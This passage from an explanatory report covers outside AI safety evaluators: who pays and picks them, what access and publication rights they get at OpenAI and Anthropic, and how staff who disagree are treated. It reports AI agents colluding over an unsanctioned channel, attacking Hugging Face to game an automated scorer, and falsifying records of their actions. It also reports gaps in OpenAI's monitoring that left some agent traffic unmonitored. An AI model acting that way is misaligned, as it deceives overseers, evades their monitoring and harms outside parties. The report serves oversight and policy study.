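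Because the four changes were introduced together, we can't tell from the experiment how much difference it makes who pays. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, so that part probably helped on its own, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked their readings, and those known for leniency would still win business if plants could choose their auditors. Paying reviewers from a central fund might therefore achieve little by itself.

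### What does not carry over to AI

Pollution is fairly easy to remeasure because a second team can sample the same chimney with the same equipment and get a number in the same units. Some AI safety claims can be checked in a similar way, such as the share of known attacks a classifier blocks, as long as the second team tests the same version. But there is no agreed unit for the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's work. Researchers told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often provide little information about other settings, and that models increasingly recognise tests and may change their behaviour to pass.

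Paying AI reviewers for accuracy is difficult because there is no agreed measurement to check their findings against. They would earn their bonuses by agreeing with a second group of reviewers, who might have the same blind spots. A reviewer who correctly identified a problem that the second group missed could lose money. It would be safer to repeat the parts of a review that can be repeated and pay a flat fee for the rest.

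Random assignment would also be harder for AI. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, and any of them could take the same standard samples. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI, and an expert on biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. New reviewers need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complicated clients, such as companies whose books take a long time to understand.

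The effect probably would not be the same size in AI either. The old system in Gujarat was so bad that the regulator and the auditors agreed before the study that it produced unreliable information. AI evaluators may already be much more honest, and a similar reform would then have less to fix. The result is stronger evidence that incentives can change what reviewers report than of how much they would change it in AI.

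### How AI reviewers get their money

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, does not accept payment for its assessments. According to NPR, it takes no money from AI companies or their employees, although companies let it use their products without paying for all the computing power. It depends on donors, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

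This removes the fear of losing a fee, but METR still needs the companies' cooperation. It acknowledged in one report that working with unreleased models and using free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with developers. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

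Some ties of this kind are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Disclosure at least helps outsiders decide how much to discount a favourable finding. Donors can also introduce bias, which may push towards unfavourable findings. A donor who gives money because they think AI is dangerous may prefer to fund groups that find danger.

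The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) similarly refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). When someone asked whether Google DeepMind had paid AVERI for an audit, Miles Brundage, lead author of the auditing proposal discussed earlier, replied that AVERI had taken no compensation.

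It is unclear whether donations could pay for regular reviews of every major developer. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Refusing fees also does little to strengthen a reviewer's bargaining position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms because evaluators have no legal right to conduct evaluations.

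### Accenture and the open letter

Anthropic, by contrast, chose a consulting firm, Accenture, to provide its first embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the team will test models and their safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

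Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic had announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its Claude models, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on them. They also planned to invest together in a centre inside Accenture for designing new products. Accenture therefore stands to earn money when its clients adopt the models its evaluators are judging, and a damaging safety report could make those clients hesitate.

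NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluation did not address this potential conflict. Accenture referred NPR to the press releases, and Anthropic did not respond. In its announcement, Anthropic had described Accenture's work with business customers as an advantage because Accenture sees how companies use AI. That experience is relevant expertise, but it does not address the concern about money.

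On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluators, that the evaluators have no other significant commercial business with those companies, and that no payment or reward depends on the evaluators' findings.

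Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. It may meet the condition on payment, depending on its contract, which could set a fixed fee regardless of the findings. The letter does not rule out fixed fees, so an evaluator could meet all the conditions and still worry about losing the next contract over a harsh report. METR's policy is stricter than the letter in that respect.

Anthropic has since given its own definition of independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), which states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The difference from the letter matters for Accenture. A large consulting firm could do significant business with Anthropic without depending on it, and so meet Anthropic's definition but not the researchers'.

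Anthropic's test has some merit, because losing one client hurts a firm with many clients less than it hurts a small evaluator with a single customer. But the managers responsible for the Anthropic account may care a great deal about keeping it, even if the firm could survive without it. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had other clients too. The researchers' rule is also easier to check, because a commercial partnership is usually public, while financial dependence is a matter of degree.

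AFP reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work itself because the work is urgent and important, but believes that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic gave no date for the change, so outsiders should judge the arrangement by its present funding.

ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will offer similar work to other developers. More clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but would also give it more reason to seek a reputation among developers for being easy to work with. METR, which planned to use its own funding, now also has employee-like access at Anthropic, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. If Accenture and METR publish on the same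 risk, outsiders could compare the findings of a reviewer that Anthropic pays with those of one it does not.

### Other ways to choose and pay

The main alternatives differ in who picks the reviewer and in what a lenient reviewer stands to lose.

| Arrangement | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | What a lenient reviewer risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fund | The fund | AI companies jointly, perhaps with donors | Future assignments from the fund |
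| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer | Its licence |
| Liability insurers | The insurer, which may do the work itself | The developer, through premiums | Its own capital |
| State-appointed auditors | A government body | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Future appointments |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading company would contribute a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Their example of 0.05% would have raised $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference. A company could no longer dismiss a reviewer it disliked, but if contributions were voluntary, companies could still punish the fund by giving less. A legal duty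 to contribute would largely prevent that.

Under a licensing system, a government sets safety goals and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials and can update their methods faster. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that a guaranteed market would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers to a field in which most experts now work for the developers.

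The objection to licensing verifiers is that they would compete for business from the developers they are supposed to judge. Scholl points out that the credit rating agencies also had government approval before 2008. Strict ratings would have lost them business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. The threat of losing a licence deters leniency only if the government is likely to discover the leniency in time and is willing to revoke the licence. It might hesitate to close a verifier because there are so few qualified AI evaluators.

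AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk charges too little and must later pay the claims, so it has a financial reason to be accurate even though the developer is its customer. This works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to insure. An insurer with $10 billion of capital loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has little reason to distinguish between them. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks could be global, unlike the more local risks of cars. Outsiders would learn only the price of the insurance unless insurers also published their assessments.

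State appointment is the closest match to the Gujarat experiment. A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them itself and pay them a fixed fee from a levy on developers. This would stop developers from shopping for auditors, but it would require trusting the government, which may have its own reasons to want a model cleared or blocked. Choosing at random from the list would limit favouritism. Such a reform would be unusual. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its auditor directly. After Enron, three former heads of the US financial regulator spoke in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but even that milder proposal failed.

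### Who picks the auditor under current laws and proposals

US lawmakers have mostly favoured licensed private verifiers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire verifiers, who would audit each developer's risk management and report to federal overseers. According to AI Frontiers, developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers under this bill and similar state schemes.

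California's SB 813 took a voluntary approach. A developer that met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general would gain protection from some lawsuits. That protection would make a lenient verifier more valuable to the developer. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed this session, but Gizmodo reported in September 2026 that it had become law.

Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 creating a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court without giving it full immunity. The limit should make it easier for the state to compare the verifiers' work, but a developer that dislikes one can still try the others.

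The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is looser than any of these. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord, which includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC reports that it is still unclear how the evaluators will be funded, what access they will have and who they will report to. A company could therefore hire a business partner as its evaluator and still claim to keep the pledge.

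The FRONTIER Act would be easier to strengthen, because it already provides for licensed verifiers and federal overseers. Congress could let the overseers assign each developer a verifier and set the fee, which the developer would still pay. The overseers could also send a second verifier to repeat some tests without warning. Developers would then have no say over who reviewed them, and a verifier would gain nothing from a reputation for leniency.

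## What can outside evaluators inside an AI company see and publish?

What outside evaluators can see and publish depends almost entirely on what the company agrees to, because they generally have no legal right of entry. In 2026 the terms ranged from a three-week exercise, with only a summary made public, to office space at Anthropic and permission to publish without prior approval.

### Five parts of access

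Companies often describe the access they give evaluators as "deep", but outsiders learn very little from that word. Outsiders can learn more by asking separately which models and records the evaluators can see, which staff they can talk to, how much time they have, and what they can publish.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine all of its internals and retrain it to find out what it can do.

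Records include training data, incident reports, the company's own test results, and transcripts of what AI agents did. Staff can explain the records and mention problems that nobody wrote down, but only if evaluators can talk to them, preferably without a manager listening. How much evaluators can do with all this access depends on how much time they have.

Publication determines how much of what evaluators learn reaches anyone outside the company. In the earlier probability model, it mainly affects r, the chance of reporting a problem, while the other four affect the chances of seeing and recognising it. Companies sometimes offer more of the other four in return for tighter control over publication, so an evaluator can learn a great deal about a company but tell the public almost none of it.

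### How missing access leads to wrong findings

Charnock and colleagues argue that poor access causes false clearances, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and also false alarms, where they overestimate one.

An evaluator may wrongly clear a model whose safeguards make it refuse a dangerous request that it could carry out. Access to a version without the safeguards, or to the model's written reasoning, helps the evaluator distinguish refusal from inability. Evaluators may also miss dangerous behavior because they have too little time or can send only a limited number of requests. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, an evaluator limited to 50 runs will see nothing wrong about 61% of the time. With 500 runs, that falls to under 1%.

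Too few runs can also produce a false alarm. Suppose a company is concerned about any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a dangerous task, and a model's true success rate is 40%. This model will reach the threshold by chance about 24% of the time if it is tested on 20 attempts, but less than 1% of the time if it is tested on 200. An evaluator who does not know what safeguards the released product will have may also overstate the danger to the public.

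These shortages are common. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and Britain's AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other evaluators have had more than 20 working days, enough time to design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make the term more precise:

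| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might be suitable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

The levels would let evaluators state briefly what access they had. But the levels don't cover publication, so an evaluator with AL3 access might still be unable to tell anyone what they found.

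Companies have reasons besides the risk of leaks to limit access. An evaluator who works for several developers could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes time from the staff who know most about safety. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these problems by using security controls like those proposed for internal auditors and having one employee coordinate the visit. They also suggest that the benefits of access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often invite outside reviews that no law requires. But these invitations are weak evidence that deeper access would be worthwhile, because they show only that companies find the present amount worth giving.

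### Four arrangements in 2026

The table compares three arrangements at OpenAI and one at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | People and time | What they could examine | What they could publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face inquiry at OpenAI | Three people, six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts and an archive of messages; nine researchers to question; no use of the main model involved | A detailed report, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information; a redaction statement |
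| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Two people, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
| METR's team at Anthropic, from October | Six people with company hardware and office space | Systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions |
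| OpenAI's assessors, named in November | Four organisations, with different terms for each | Selected models, records and staff; no internal Slack messages | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information; further limits for some assessors |

### The Hugging Face inquiry

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company invited in Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

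The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their work, so that they could fool it. The test's makers estimated that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

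OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six were close to questions METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. They also could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Their report therefore cannot settle whether OpenAI should have acted on the warnings it had in May and June. That question is more relevant to whether the company is well run than what the agents wrote to each other.

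Within its scope, the inquiry improved a great deal as the investigators gained time and records. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were a poor guide to how many agents declined to take part. When the investigators pointed out gaps in their evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It had found these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. On the third visit, the investigators learned that a label they had taken for a project stage was an agent's name, usually that of one of the main organisers. If they had reported after two days, they might have misunderstood who was directing the work.

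The investigators also tested whether their records were complete by trying to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it because many had small parts missing. The check is weaker evidence about agents that posted little or used other channels.

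In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

### Using AI to read the evidence

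Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators had to give most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only parts of it.

METR describes several mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

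About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol too, so the investigators were relying on a model that had taken part in the incident. They found no specific case of it lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reports. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

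These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes fairly directly from the archive, but the account of why agents joined the attack deserves less confidence because it depends more on examples that the AI agents picked out and summarised. The investigators tried to check such examples by hand, and they point out that they could not have done the work in the time available without AI. They believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. More time on site would therefore have helped, even though they already had the records.

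### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

That same summer, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors the AI agents that its staff use. The researchers saw internal code and documents, under escort and on OpenAI's devices. They wanted to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to determine whether agents could, in principle, avoid the monitoring.

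METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system, including one that could have let an agent take hundreds of actions without being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* gives METR's estimate that about 75% to 94% of agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, counting only models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, which left 6% to 25% outside the system's reach. These shares would have been almost impossible to estimate from outside the company.

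The public learned much less than OpenAI. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. According to CNA, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any removals. They published the summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended.

OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked this. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the monitoring was flawed in July, but only OpenAI's word that it has fixed the flaws. The evaluators could have tested the repairs in a short return visit.

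### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees the same level of access to its systems as its own staff. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. CNA reports that Anthropic can still remove some information, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of how its models are built.

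This arrangement gives outsiders a standard for judging Anthropic. If METR found that the company's own risk assessors could open records that METR could not, Anthropic would be breaking its stated terms. But Anthropic might restrict what its own risk assessors can see, and METR would then face the same restriction. "Privileged information" could also cover a lot, because the term usually refers to confidential legal advice, and companies often involve lawyers after an incident, when reviewers have most reason to ask for documents.

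Evaluators' freedom to choose what they investigate may matter as much as the narrow redactions. In the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators could not follow the evidence past 13 July. A team allowed to assess Anthropic's incidents in general should be freer to investigate what happened before and after an attack, including how managers responded.

### OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access"

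In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The AI blogger thezvi quotes their terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
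| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) | A single training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Watching training runs by examining the inside of models | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

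These terms are better than those of most earlier outside tests. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside teams test early versions of its models using their own methods. Depending on what each assessment needs, the new assessors can also get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk with the people responsible. METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it covers.

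But these assessors cannot do several things that an employee can, such as talk freely with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore could not easily report a problem in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to speak to employees.

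None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other. Reports to management usually present a settled view, while messages may show who had doubts and when. In the Hugging Face case, such messages could help establish who knew about the early warning signs and how they interpreted them.

The assessments are also narrow in scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The company and METR have tentatively agreed on a broader study of monitoring, but not on what it will cover. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams, which gives it some control over appointments as well as access.

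OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request formal statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for the safety claims in question.

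Her answer is reasonable for a narrow technical question, because an assessor testing whether one training run rewarded deception probably needs the records of that run more than every message in the company. But her answer is a poor defence of the original promise, which was about access in general. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face inquiry until the company dismissed him, called that promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. If OpenAI widens the later assessments, this criticism will look premature.

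Apollo's publication terms are stronger than its access to staff. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish something an employee said unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers still would not know what information was missing.

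### What a redaction statement can tell readers

When a company removes material from a report, readers usually cannot tell whether it cut a product name or the main finding. A redaction statement is a public note on whether the removed material mattered to the report's conclusions.

The Hugging Face report states on its first page that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model was trained and used, and the report marks where.

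METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains a similar statement covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For that report, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside the four companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR used a different process in an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, where it saw both the full and redacted drafts and commented publicly on Anthropic's choices about what to remove.

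Even a completely honest redaction statement has limits. It covers only what the evaluators saw, so readers cannot learn from it that the company withheld a file from the evaluators. And if the evaluators have agreed to answer only narrow questions, the company can remove a good deal of worrying material without affecting their conclusions.

Evaluators' own interests can also affect what they publish. METR admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly because it needs to stay on good terms with developers and does not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, although it stands by its conclusions. The admission is some evidence of METR's candour, but it also gives outsiders reason to be a little more cautious about what METR chooses to emphasise.

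### Does deeper access produce new findings?

Two results from earlier in 2026 suggest that deeper access can change an evaluator's conclusions in either direction. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. In a June progress report for its supporters, METR (2026) claimed that deeper access at the four companies had allowed it to put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed. METR has an interest in telling its donors that access is valuable, but the claim is plausible because many caveats in safety reviews are about what the reviewers could not check.

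A report that METR published on 5 November 2026 is a fuller test of what outside evaluators can see and publish. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's researchers studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI to develop AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described this study as separate from the embedded evaluators' work. The October terms on publication therefore did not apply to it.

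METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training, and internal surveys of staff. It also conducted about 15 interviews, on topics agreed beforehand. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive, according to METR's account, which thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

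The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and its other evidence, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

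METR has several reservations about the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive.

Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An evaluator who had access to staff but not to records might have badly overestimated the speedup.

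### Comparing METR's estimate with Anthropic's

In September Anthropic had said that it found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress attributable to AI. METR's estimate of 1.9 does not directly contradict this, because it covers faster progress from all causes, whereas Anthropic was talking only about the part due to AI.

METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, so if AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is less than double. The same calculation gives about 2.4 times at the top of METR's confidence interval and 1.4 times at the bottom. METR's evidence is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement but doesn't confirm it.

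The periods differ as well. METR included three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October, so it had evidence that Anthropic may not have had when it made its statement. A doubling also has to last for some time before anyone can call it sustained.

People can still disagree about how Anthropic's own rules apply to METR's findings. Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, read her METR colleagues' report alongside the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy.

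### How much of this was new?

Part of the result was already public. thezvi notes that the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, estimated the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. A similar report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. Both figures are within METR's interval, so METR's estimate of 1.9 does not show that Anthropic had understated the acceleration. METR's estimate is higher than the Haiku figure because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

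Including the unreleased models made the evidence of an acceleration considerably stronger. They make it much less likely that one unusually good model, Claude Mythos, had produced a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, an explanation that the public models alone left open. METR could also rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this and had changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times.

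McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. This agreement is hard to interpret. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress during METR's research. But NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* points out that the company was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome evidence that its models were improving quickly.

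Publication was the weakest part of the exercise. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose the removal and to say that its conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like. METR's researchers did not fully agree on how to interpret the data, and readers cannot tell who was right.

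McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that METR was worried about. The safety argument is serious, but the company also has a commercial interest in the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell which reason decided any particular deletion.

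Anthropic could let a second group of reviewers read the full report in confidence and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. That would keep the details from competitors. thezvi favours a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the full report.

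## What happens to AI company staff who disagree?

AI company staff have some legal protection if they report a serious danger to a manager or regulator, but very little if they report it to an outside evaluator. That gap began to matter in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work.

### Why reviewers need people who disagree

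Reviewers can only ask for files they know about. Staff know which tests the company dropped to meet a deadline, which results their colleagues disputed, and who could explain them. If staff speak frankly, reviewers are therefore more likely to see the decisive evidence and recognise it. When staff are afraid to talk, reviewers may mistake their silence for agreement.

An employee who objects privately, such as in a message to a manager, may get a problem fixed quickly, but a reviewer may never find out. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats described such a case in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly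 answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it replied in August to an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group.

The warnings seem to have been good. At the end of October, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. A known attack is easier to catch, but even a few hours' notice would have been useful in July.

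A formal objection goes on record and requires an answer, so a reviewer can later check what managers knew and why they went ahead. An employee can also talk to an evaluator, who is an expert outside the chain of command, without making the concern public. Public disclosure reaches everybody, but it can expose real secrets, and the employee may lose their job.

### How OpenAI came to dismiss three researchers

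Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni worked on the company's own investigation of it. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

All three wanted to preserve researchers' ability to monitor a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI had recently redesigned its models so they could think longer before writing each piece of this reasoning. The change seems to make the models more capable but may leave less for people to read.

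The fullest account of what happened next is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and was authorised to speak to Greenblatt about it before sending him a version without company secrets.

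Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from the investigators, while Korbak worried that they would not get enough access.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that hid more of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak, and its security team asked Korbak, Balesni and Wang to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with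 him to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

### The two accounts

The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason, and Understanding AI quotes all three.

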